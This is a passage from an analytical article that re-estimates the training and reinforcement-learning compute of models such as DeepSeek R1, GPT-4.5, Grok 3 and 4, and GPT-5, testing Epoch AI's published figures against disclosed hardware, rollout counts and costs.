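These hours rule out the January estimate. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips and, in most accounts, the same 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Running at that speed without pause, the chips would perform 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 147,000 hours. Erdil's estimate of 6 × 10²³ covered only R1-Zero, whose 101,000 hours allow at most 3.6 × 10²³ at that speed. Even if every operation had used faster 8-bit arithmetic, the chips would have had to run at about 85 percent of their 8-bit peak to reach the estimate. DeepSeek's pretraining run reached 23 to 35 percent,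 depending on the peak used.

The new paper also gives the batch size, which turns out to be the main source of the error.

| R1-Zero | Erdil's inputs | DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Rollouts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Tokens per rollout | 4,000 on average | Limit of 32,768, raised to 65,536 after step 8,200 |
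| Tokens in total | 2.1 trillion | At most 0.21 trillion |

DeepSeek uses "training batch size" for the number of rollouts in a step, which was 32 × 16 = 512. If the 1,024 in its earlier work was also a number of rollouts, Erdil's calculation counted the factor of 64 twice. Without the extra factor, the other January inputs give 33 billion tokens and about 1 × 10²² FLOP.

A new calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose that rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, as Erdil inferred, and 16,000 tokens after DeepSeek raised the maximum length. The 16,000 is a guess, twice the length Erdil gives for the end of the earlier curve. On these assumptions, the run generated 35 billion tokens and took 1 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3 percent of pretraining. The maximum lengths limit the error in that guess. If every rollout had reached its maximum, the run would have taken 6 × 10²² FLOP,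 counting 8 FLOP per parameter. Attention on such long texts could roughly double that, but the total would still be less than a quarter of the January estimate.

| Basis for R1-Zero's RL compute | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate | 6.1 × 10²³ | 19% |
| 101,000 hours at 100% utilisation | 3.6 × 10²³ | 11% |
| 101,000 hours at 35%, as in pretraining | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3.8% |
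| 101,000 hours at 10% | 3.6 × 10²² | 1.1% |
| Disclosed rollouts, with assumed lengths | 1.0 × 10²² | 0.3% |

The last row implies a utilisation of only about 3 percent, and the timing of the run supports this. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 training steps, so the run had 650 such rounds, averaging 18 minutes each. DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. If each round had to wait for a single rollout of the maximum length, generation alone would have taken about 143 of the 198 hours, and most of the chips would have been nearly idle for much of that time.

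Erdil had considered this possibility and rejected it, arguing in the January article that RL could have used as many GPU-hours as pretraining only if utilisation had fallen to around 5 percent, which Erdil called unrealistic. Utilisation probably did fall that far. But the number of rollouts was a hundred times smaller than Erdil had assumed, so Erdil was right that R1's RL took little compute compared with pretraining, and the gap was wider than the estimate suggested.

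*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* later put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75 percent of pretraining compute, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) put R1's post-training at about 5 percent of overall compute. Both figures are ratios of GPU-hours, so they are better read as upper limits on the FLOP ratios.

The 147,000 hours also cover two models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek trained R1 from the V3 base model rather than from R1-Zero. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples derived from R1-Zero's outputs, then applied RL, a larger round of fine-tuning and more RL. The larger round made two or three passes over about 805,000 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. This took 2 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.1 percent of pretraining compute.

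The whole-pipeline rule leaves out separate helper models, so R1's entry should not include R1-Zero's training. R1's own 41,000 hours are 1.5 percent of the 2.66 million hours that Erdil calculated for pretraining, close to InstructGPT's 1.8 percent three years earlier. Counting R1-Zero as a necessary stage of R1 would raise the share to 5.5 percent. Either way, leaving out R1's post-training has very little effect on a trend line.

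### Reasoning models with even less RL

NVIDIA was one of two other developers that published enough in spring 2025 for an estimate of RL compute. Its Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and used 140,000 H100-hours of RL, which Epoch AI converted to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 0.4 percent of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to pretrain the original base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

NVIDIA used more compute to retrain Meta's model after shrinking it than it used for the RL. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA first cut the model from 405 billion to 253 billion parameters. It then trained the smaller model on 65 billion tokens to imitate a teacher model, and on another 88 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining data. By the usual formula, these 153 billion tokens took 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.5 times as much as the RL. The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute is about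 1 percent, before adding the fine-tuning, if this retraining counts as post-training, and 0.4 percent if it counts as pretraining.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less compute for RL. Epoch AI counted 90 RL steps with 64 problems each and eight attempts per problem, or about 46,000 rollouts. It guessed from the middle of a plot that rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, which gives 460 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the total for the 14-billion-parameter model is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, under 0.01 percent of its pretraining compute. Counting 8 FLOP per parameter per token (8N) would raise this by a third. OpenAI had used more than a hundred times as much compute on the RL for InstructGPT.

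Both developers managed with so little because they started from other models' reasoning. Before any RL, NVIDIA fine-tuned Ultra on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. NVIDIA found that fine-tuning brought Ultra close to R1 but not past it, and that RL then took it further on a test of graduate-level science questions. In NVIDIA's early experiments with its smaller models, reasoning RL gave worse results than such fine-tuning, so NVIDIA skipped it for those models.

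These cases are therefore poor guides to o1 and o3, which had no stronger public reasoning model to copy. But they show that a high score on a reasoning benchmark is not evidence of a large RL stage.

### Dario Amodei on spending

The only hint about the leading American companies' budgets came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, he wrote that all developers were still spending little on the RL stage, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for very large gains. He added that companies were working to raise this spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

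It isn't clear whether the two small amounts describe real models or only illustrate the point. Amodei would also have known Anthropic's costs much better than OpenAI's. Epoch AI concluded only that RL budgets were well below hundreds of millions of dollars. It converted that threshold to about 10²⁶ FLOP, based on DeepSeek-V3's cost of roughly $6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That conversion assumes a dollar buys as many operations in RL as in pretraining. At the pretraining rate, $1 million buys about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. R1-Zero cost $202,000. If its RL took 1 × 10²² FLOP, $1 million would buy only about 5 × 10²² FLOP of RL. Amodei's larger amount, $1 million, would then be about 0.1 percent of the pretraining compute of a model like GPT-4o, compared with 1.3 percent at the pretraining rate.

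### Why benchmark imputation fails for reasoning models

Epoch AI had estimated the undisclosed training compute of many models before o1 from their test scores, a method called benchmark imputation. To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true value was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

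Epoch AI did not apply the imputation method to reasoning models, because the compute they use while answering also raises their scores. For example, users can switch reasoning on and off in NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron Super. *Llama-Nemotron* reports that the model scores 67.5 percent on the 2024 AIME with reasoning on and 16.7 percent with it off. On the graduate-level science test, the scores are 66.7 and 50.0 percent. The parameters and training compute are the same in both modes, but imputing the compute from these scores would produce two different values.

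The choice of benchmarks also matters more. DeepSeek's R1 and the ordinary chat version of V3 have the same pretraining. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics test, compared with 39.2 for V3, but only 90.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 88.5. Estimating compute from mathematics scores would therefore make R1's training run look vastly larger than V3's, with a much smaller difference if MMLU were used instead. Whatever the benchmark, imputation could not have measured the RL stage, because its average error, a factor of 2.2, is too large to distinguish a post-training share of 20 percent from zero.

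Epoch AI therefore lists o1 and o3 among the models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but labels them "Speculative" and gives no compute estimate. It reasons that each probably has a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o and that OpenAI had enough chips to train at this scale. These reasons concern the total compute and give no information about the RL. Epoch AI thinks the smaller versions, such as o1-mini and o3-mini, probably fall below the threshold.

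For a study of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI assumed that RL for the o-series took between 1 and 30 percent of the base model's compute (the 10th and 90th percentiles), and that the base models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It put GPT-4o's compute at 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Combining the two low ends gives 1 × 10²³ FLOP of RL compute, and combining the two high ends gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 150 times as much. This range was good enough for adding up a company's spending, but it is too wide to be of much use for placing one model on a chart.

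If o3 used ten times o1's RL compute on the same base, both models fit within the range of 1 to 30 percent only if o1 is at 1 to 3 percent and o3 at 10 to 30 percent. The study covered the version of o3 that OpenAI previewed in December 2024, which may have had less training than the one released in April. The range also leaves out a fifth of the probability. Still, 10 to 30 percent is a reasonable guess for o3, and it would make o3 the first of these models whose RL compute was too large to ignore.

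### The forecast that RL would catch up

In its analysis of o1 and o3, Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every three to five months. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold in the four months between the two releases, while the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Once RL compute reached that scale, it could grow no faster than total training compute, and progress in reasoning models might slow down too.

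How long RL compute takes to catch up with total training compute depends on where it starts. Epoch AI assumed that the largest RL runs were near its estimate for R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and that the largest total was over 10²⁶ FLOP. The table gives the catch-up time from three starting points, assuming the total starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fourfold a year.

| RL compute at the start | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
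|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP (Epoch AI's assumption) | 8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 1 × 10²³ FLOP | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 1 × 10²² FLOP (R1-Zero, from disclosed rollouts) | 14 months | 20 months | 27 months |

The middle row is what o3 would have used if o1's RL matched the lower figure for R1-Zero. Epoch AI had argued that o1 and o3 could not be many orders of magnitude below the largest runs, because two less prominent models had already exceeded 10²³ FLOP in RL. DeepSeek's disclosure probably puts one of them below that figure, and the other, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, exceeded it only if its chips ran at more than about 20 percent utilisation. However, this correction only delays the forecast by months, because at this growth rate RL compute increases tenfold in less than half a year.

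The growth rate is the weaker assumption, since it comes from a single pair of models. Epoch AI measured the four months from o1's full release in December 2024. Counting from o1-preview's release in September gives seven months, and at tenfold growth every seven months, RL compute starting from 6 × 10²³ FLOP would need about two years to catch up. Release dates are also only a rough guide to when OpenAI trained the models.

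Epoch AI gave several reasons the growth could stop earlier. RL needs difficult problems with checkable answers, and developers might not find or write enough of them. Skills learned in mathematics and programming might not carry over to other work. Developers might also need so many trial runs to choose problems and scoring methods that too little compute would be left for a larger final run. Neither counting rule includes the compute used for this research.

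## February to July 2025: the estimates for GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3, and ten days later OpenAI released GPT-4.5. xAI released Grok 4 in July. Neither company published the training compute for these models. Epoch AI based its estimate for GPT-4.5 on test scores, and its estimate for Grok 3 on the size of xAI's cluster and xAI's comparisons with an older model. It estimated Grok 4's training compute by scaling up from Grok 3.

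### GPT-4.5

Unlike o1, GPT-4.5 was not trained to reason at length before answering, so Epoch AI could still use benchmark imputation to estimate its training compute. In its mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI puts the estimate at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times its figure for GPT-4, and labels it "Low-precision".

This estimate is probably too low. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the errors ranged from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 5.0 (a 90 percent interval), so GPT-4.5 could have used as much as 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest model in those tests had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the estimate for GPT-4.5 is also an extrapolation. Test scores level off near the top of the scale, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. If OpenAI got less benefit from a very large run than the trend predicts, imputation would underestimate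 the run's compute. Epoch AI notes in the same list that GPT-4.1, released two months later, performed better than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI hinted at a larger increase in compute. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, infers a possible tenfold increase from a remark by OpenAI that models gain new abilities each time compute grows tenfold. The remark doesn't specify which earlier model is the baseline. A tenfold increase over GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be 2.1 × 10²⁶, and a tenfold increase over Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o would be 3.8 × 10²⁶.

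GPT-4 is the more likely baseline. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole version number, so half a version would mean about a tenfold increase. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, gives a 90 percent interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. Even the lower end, multiplied by ten, is more than the figure listed for GPT-4.5.

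The best evidence concerns the hardware. In its study of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI calculated GPT-4.5's cost from the number of chips and days, which it said it knew more about than the FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days (the 10th and 90th percentiles), probably from May to September 2024. It based the number of chips on a third-party estimate and satellite images of Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona. The table converts these assumptions to FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, or 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100 per hour.

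| Basis for GPT-4.5 | H100-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark imputation | – | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Ten times GPT-4 | – | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 40,000 chips for 90 days | 86 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 63,000 chips for 122 days (midpoint) | 185 million | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 chips for 165 days | 396 million | 5.6 × 10²⁶ |

If the imputed figure is right, the chips ran at 21 percent utilisation assuming the smallest cluster and shortest run, or 10 percent at the midpoint. A new cluster can run inefficiently, but 10 percent would be very low for pretraining.

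Epoch AI's later cost figures for GPT-4.5 also imply more than 10²⁶ FLOP, although they differ. The main text of its September 2025 article on GPT-5 puts GPT-4.5's pretraining at around $200 million, but a note says GPT-4.5's cost was probably slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, $200 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $450 million buys 3.2 × 10²⁶. A figure of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, uncertain by a factor of two, fits all the evidence except the central imputed value.

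Including post-training makes almost no difference to the total for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that post-training cost $2 million, or 1 percent of its $200 million estimate for pretraining. It seems to have based that ratio on what was usual for models of the time, not on information about GPT-4.5 itself.

Epoch AI named Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset above 10²⁶ FLOP, in an analysis of how many models pass each compute threshold. This is correct by release date, whichever compute estimate one uses for GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5's training probably ended in September 2024, when Grok 3's cluster had just started up, so OpenAI probably reached that scale first.

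### Grok 3

xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee. Fortune (2024) quoted Musk's post of 2 September 2024 announcing that Colossus had come online that weekend. In early January 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported, Musk announced that pretraining had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 2's. The launch followed on 17 February.

In an early-2025 version of *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI estimated Grok 3's training compute at 4.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It based the estimate on the training time of the 100,000 chips and on xAI's statements that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 used around 15 times more than Grok 2. Epoch AI kept the figure in its mid-2025 list.

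The comparison with Grok 2 is not fully independent evidence, because Epoch AI based its figure for Grok 2, 2.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP, partly on xAI's comparison of that model with Grok 3. The comparison with GPT-4 gives only a minimum. If Grok 2 used at least 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 15 times as much is at least 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The factor of 15 is also at the high end of what xAI claimed. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reported that xAI's researchers gave a range of 10 to 15 times at the launch. Buntz's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3* (2025) used the same two numbers for the hardware, reporting that Colossus was ten times as powerful as xAI's previous supercomputer, or closer to 15 times according to Musk. A cluster 15 times as fast delivers 15 times the compute only if it trains for the same length of time at the same utilisation.

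Buntz also cites Wikipedia for a figure of around 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3. The figure is weak evidence, but it is equivalent to 100,000 chips running for about 83 days, which fits between September and early January.

| Basis for Grok 3 | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Ten times Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 15 times Grok 2 | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 200 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 chips from 1 September to early January at 40% | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |
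| Epoch AI's entry | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI's estimate is the highest of these. To reach that total by early January, all the chips would have had to train the model from the first day at 44 percent utilisation. If training continued until the launch, 32 percent would have been enough. Both rates are normal for pretraining, but they leave little time for the start-up problems that Buntz describes, such as mismatched firmware and faulty cables. Reaching the same total with only 200 million GPU-hours would have required 65 percent utilisation.

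The true figure is therefore probably between 3 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range well within the error that Epoch AI's "Confident" label for the entry allows.

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 doesn't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning (RL), although xAI also released a reasoning version of the model trained with RL. The size of the RL stage became clearer only when xAI launched Grok 4.

### What xAI disclosed about Grok 4

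The opening slide of the Grok 4 livestream on 9 July 2025 showed Grok 4 with the same amount of pretraining compute as Grok 3 and ten times as much RL compute. Grok 4's RL compute appeared to equal its pretraining compute. The slide did not make clear whether "compute" meant FLOP or GPU-time.

No developer had previously claimed so much RL. xAI's other statements support the rough scale but don't make the unit clear. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the written announcement, describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster that had grown to 200,000 chips, with over ten times as much compute as before. The Information reported that the tenfold increase was relative to Grok 3. According to R&D World, xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba instead claimed that Grok 4 used ten times more RL compute than any rival model. xAI could hardly have known this, because OpenAI had not published how much it used.

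If the slide was drawn to scale, Grok 3's RL was about a tenth of its pretraining, with both measured in the same unknown unit. That is too little to explain why xAI's comparisons with Grok 2 ranged from 10 to 15 times. If pretraining used 10 times Grok 2's compute, adding RL would bring the total to only 11 times.

Musk made a much larger claim at the launch, which R&D World also reported, that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, for a total of "100 times more training than Grok 2". The slide contradicts this if "training" means all of it. With the same pretraining compute as Grok 3 and at most that much RL compute, Grok 4's total could be at most twice its pretraining compute. Musk seems to have multiplied a tenfold increase in pretraining by a tenfold increase in RL, which is a different and much smaller stage.

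The hardware also rules out the larger claim. One hundred times Grok 2's compute is about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but even at full 16-bit speed, 200,000 H100s could have performed only 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the 142 days between the two launches.

### Equal FLOP or equal GPU-time

If pretraining and RL used equal FLOP, the post-training ratio, r, is 1, and the whole pipeline took twice as much compute as pretraining. If they used equal GPU-time on the same chips, r is RL's utilisation divided by pretraining's, which is higher. When the slide appeared, commenters put this ratio between a fifth and a third.

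One argument for a fifth was based on xAI's prices for Grok 4, which were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Reading a prompt is computationally similar to pretraining, since the chips process many tokens together, while writing an answer is similar to generating rollouts. If prices are proportional to chip time, writing has a fifth of the utilisation of reading.

But generating rollouts accounts for only 2N of the usual 8N FLOP per token in RL, and the update accounts for the other 6N. If generation runs at a fifth of pretraining's utilisation and the update runs at pretraining's rate, generation takes as long as 10N FLOP of pretraining and the update as long as 6N. The stage therefore performs 8N FLOP in the time pretraining would perform 16N, so its overall utilisation is half of pretraining's rather than a fifth. Prices also depend on profit margins and competition.

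Idle chips lower the ratio further. The timings in *RollPacker* imply a ratio of about 30 percent, and the timings in *History Rhymes*, where responses were longer, imply 22 percent or less. A fifth to a third is therefore a reasonable range, though a well-designed asynchronous system could achieve a higher ratio.

The table applies these ratios to Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 and to the lower figure based on ten times Grok 2's compute. It treats both figures as pretraining compute.

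| RL in Grok 4 | r | Total if pretraining took 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Total if pretraining took 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal FLOP | 100% | 9.3 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Equal GPU-time, a third of the utilisation | 33% | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Equal GPU-time, a fifth of the utilisation | 20% | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |

xAI's timetable makes equal GPU-time more likely. At 40 percent utilisation, pretraining took 208 million H100-hours on the lower figure and 326 million on the higher one. All 200,000 chips could have spent the same time on RL in 43 to 68 days, well within the 142 days between launches. For equal FLOP at a third of pretraining's utilisation, they would have needed 130 to 204 days. The lower end fits, but only if nearly the whole cluster did nothing else, and xAI also had customers to serve and experiments to run.

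RL could have begun before Grok 3's launch, as soon as pretraining finished in early January. This allows up to 187 days, still too few for RL to match the higher estimate of pretraining compute. xAI also reported a sixfold improvement in the "compute efficiency" of its training from new infrastructure and algorithms. That would make it easier for RL to match pretraining in FLOP if much of the improvement was higher utilisation, but not if the model learned more from each operation.

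### Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4

As of September 2026, Epoch AI described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Subtracting its earlier estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 leaves about 4 × 10²⁵ for RL, or 8 percent of pretraining. This is too little for RL to have used as much GPU-time as pretraining at the usual ratios, and far too little for it to have used as much FLOP.

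The total fits better with less pretraining. If RL used 20 to 33 percent as much compute as pretraining, a total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies 3.8 to 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, which is within the plausible range for Grok 3. If RL and pretraining used equal compute, the total implies 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, slightly below that range. The published total is rounded, and a small change in either the total or the pretraining estimate changes the implied RL compute a great deal.

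Epoch AI also estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on Grok 3's known training resources and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It cautioned that xAI's statements were often vague and that the estimates of both FLOP and GPU-hours were very uncertain.

The two estimates do not fit together well. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million H100-hours would provide at most 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would require 57 percent utilisation, above the 30 to 50 percent that Epoch AI's methods guide gives as typical for large runs.

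A large RL stage makes the mismatch worse because it lowers average utilization. If pretraining ran at 40 percent utilization and RL ran for the same amount of time at a fifth to a third of that rate, the average was 24 to 27 percent. At that average, 246 million GPU-hours would deliver 2.1 to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the full 5 × 10²⁶ would require 530 to 590 million GPU-hours.

The 246 million GPU-hours are also too few for equally long pretraining and RL stages if Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 is right. In half that time, 123 million hours, H100s running at their full 16-bit speed could perform 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Pretraining on the scale of Grok 3's 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have needed 106 percent utilisation. If Grok 3 instead took the 200 million GPU-hours that Buntz reported, 46 million remain for Grok 4's RL, less than a quarter of the pretraining time.

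Eight-bit arithmetic could explain much of the mismatch. Its peak speed is higher, so 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million hours would require only 29 percent utilisation. But neither xAI's announcement nor Epoch AI's written explanation for Grok 4 mentions the number format. The explanation doesn't give a utilisation rate either, and refers readers to a notebook for the details. In its later study of research spending, Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic unless the developer had reported using eight-bit. The mismatch could also have a simpler cause, such as the FLOP and the hours being estimated separately from different statements by xAI.

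The widely quoted cost of Grok 4, $490 million, depends on the same number of H100-hours. Epoch AI calculated the cost both from rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour and from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity. Both methods gave $490 million, but their agreement doesn't confirm the number of hours, because both used it as an input. Epoch AI's figure of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity also depends on that number, as do the water and carbon emissions figures derived from it.

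If xAI spent equal GPU-time on the two stages and pretraining ran at 40 percent utilisation, Grok 4 would have taken 416 to 652 million H100-hours, costing $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion at $2 an hour. The midpoint of Epoch AI's assumptions for GPT-4.5 is about $390 million, so GPT-4.5 would have cost at most about half as much as Grok 4, rather than only slightly less.

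## August and September 2025: GPT-5, and the ranking of five models under each rule

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, departing from the usual hundredfold increase. The strength of that conclusion depends partly on the counting rule, because GPT-5's RL could have used between 10% and 200% of its pretraining compute.

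### Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5

OpenAI did not publish GPT-5's size, training data or compute. Epoch AI estimated that the model had about 100 billion active parameters and was trained on at least 30 trillion tokens. On those assumptions, the usual formula, 6 × active parameters × tokens, gives a minimum of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI's median estimate for pretraining was about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to 50 trillion tokens for a model of that size. It assumed that RL took an additional 10 to 200 percent of pretraining compute, which gave a median total of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

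The two medians imply a post-training ratio, r, of about 67 percent. The midpoint between 10 and 200 percent on a logarithmic scale is 45 percent, which would give a total of 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both medians are rounded to one digit, so the difference means little.

The estimated range for RL compute, 10 to 200 percent of pretraining compute, spans a factor of 20, but the total varies by a factor of only 2.7, from 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An error in the parameter or token count changes the total by the same proportion, because RL compute is estimated as a share of pretraining compute.

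The token count is the less certain of the two, because Epoch AI's figure of 30 trillion is only a minimum. A model that takes little compute to run can still take a lot to train if the developer uses enough text. But at 100 billion active parameters, GPT-5 would have needed about 330 trillion tokens, 11 times that minimum, for its pretraining to reach 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure that best fits the evidence on GPT-4.5.

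### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

In its September 2025 article, Epoch AI argued that RL had given OpenAI a way to improve its models with less additional compute. With the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. When post-training uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, tripling it raises the total by only 2 percent, whereas tripling pretraining nearly triples the total.

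Epoch AI estimated that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. By its figures for GPT-4.5, OpenAI could cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million. Epoch AI called this estimate rough, because it was based on limited data and the factor varies by benchmark.

The dollar amounts illustrate the saving but are a poor guide to GPT-5's budget. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, $20 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's median for GPT-5's pretraining. The $2 million for post-training is 10 percent of the pretraining cost, but RL performs only a fifth to a third as many operations per GPU-hour, so r would be 2 to 3 percent. That is below the range Epoch AI used for GPT-5. If that range is right, OpenAI spent much more on RL than the example suggests.

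A more efficient method doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped below GPT-4.5's scale, since it could have applied the same RL to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had too little time. Large-scale RL needs a lot of testing, as well as suitable tasks that take time to design and collect, and a larger model takes longer to generate each rollout. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI therefore thought that OpenAI had scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could before the release.

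Epoch AI also considered whether OpenAI kept the model small to reduce the cost of serving users. It gave this motive less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, which means training a smaller model to imitate the large one.

If GPT-5 had continued the old trend, its pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a run of that size needs at least 200,000 GPUs and that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, most of which it needed for serving users and running experiments. At 40 percent utilisation, 200,000 H100s would take nearly five months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. This shortage of chips is a good reason for OpenAI not to have attempted a run that large, but a weaker reason for GPT-5 to have used less compute than GPT-4.5, because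 OpenAI had already managed a run of GPT-4.5's size with fewer chips.

Epoch AI's comparison covers only each model's final training run. Epoch AI thought that GPT-5 had probably taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Transformer reported Epoch AI's finding as being about pretraining compute, although Epoch AI had made it about the whole final run. Both versions are probably true, but the pretraining version is safer, because the whole-run version also requires that GPT-5's RL was too small to make up the difference in pretraining compute.

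### The prediction for GPT-6, and GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI expected the pause in growth to be short, because RL compute was rising so fast that scaling it further would soon add substantially to total training compute. For example, at an r of 67 percent, tripling RL compute raises the total by 80 percent. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips, including those at its Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas.

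Epoch AI said that a shortage of good pretraining text or of RL tasks could prove it wrong. It also warned that "training compute" is hard to define. A developer might use a large model to write training data for a small one, and it isn't obvious whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters Astra was its largest training run so far and had used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a more specific statement from OpenAI's Aidan Clark: "It's the first time we've pre-trained on more than 100,000 GPUs".

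The prediction was therefore almost certainly right. "Largest" could refer to the number of chips instead of the number of operations, but the chips were also faster. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, identified them as Grace Blackwell models. Each has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 2.5 times that of an H100. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. They would pass 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days and 5.6 × 10²⁶ in 65 days. The latter is the total for GPT-4.5 if OpenAI had used the largest cluster and the longest run that Epoch AI assumed.

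Astra's compute is still unknown. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does not quantify them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page included no estimate for the model in the recent work it listed in late November 2026. Josh You told Transformer in 2025 not to expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. At the rate above, Astra would have reached that level after 116 days, so outsiders can't tell whether it did without knowing how long pretraining lasted.

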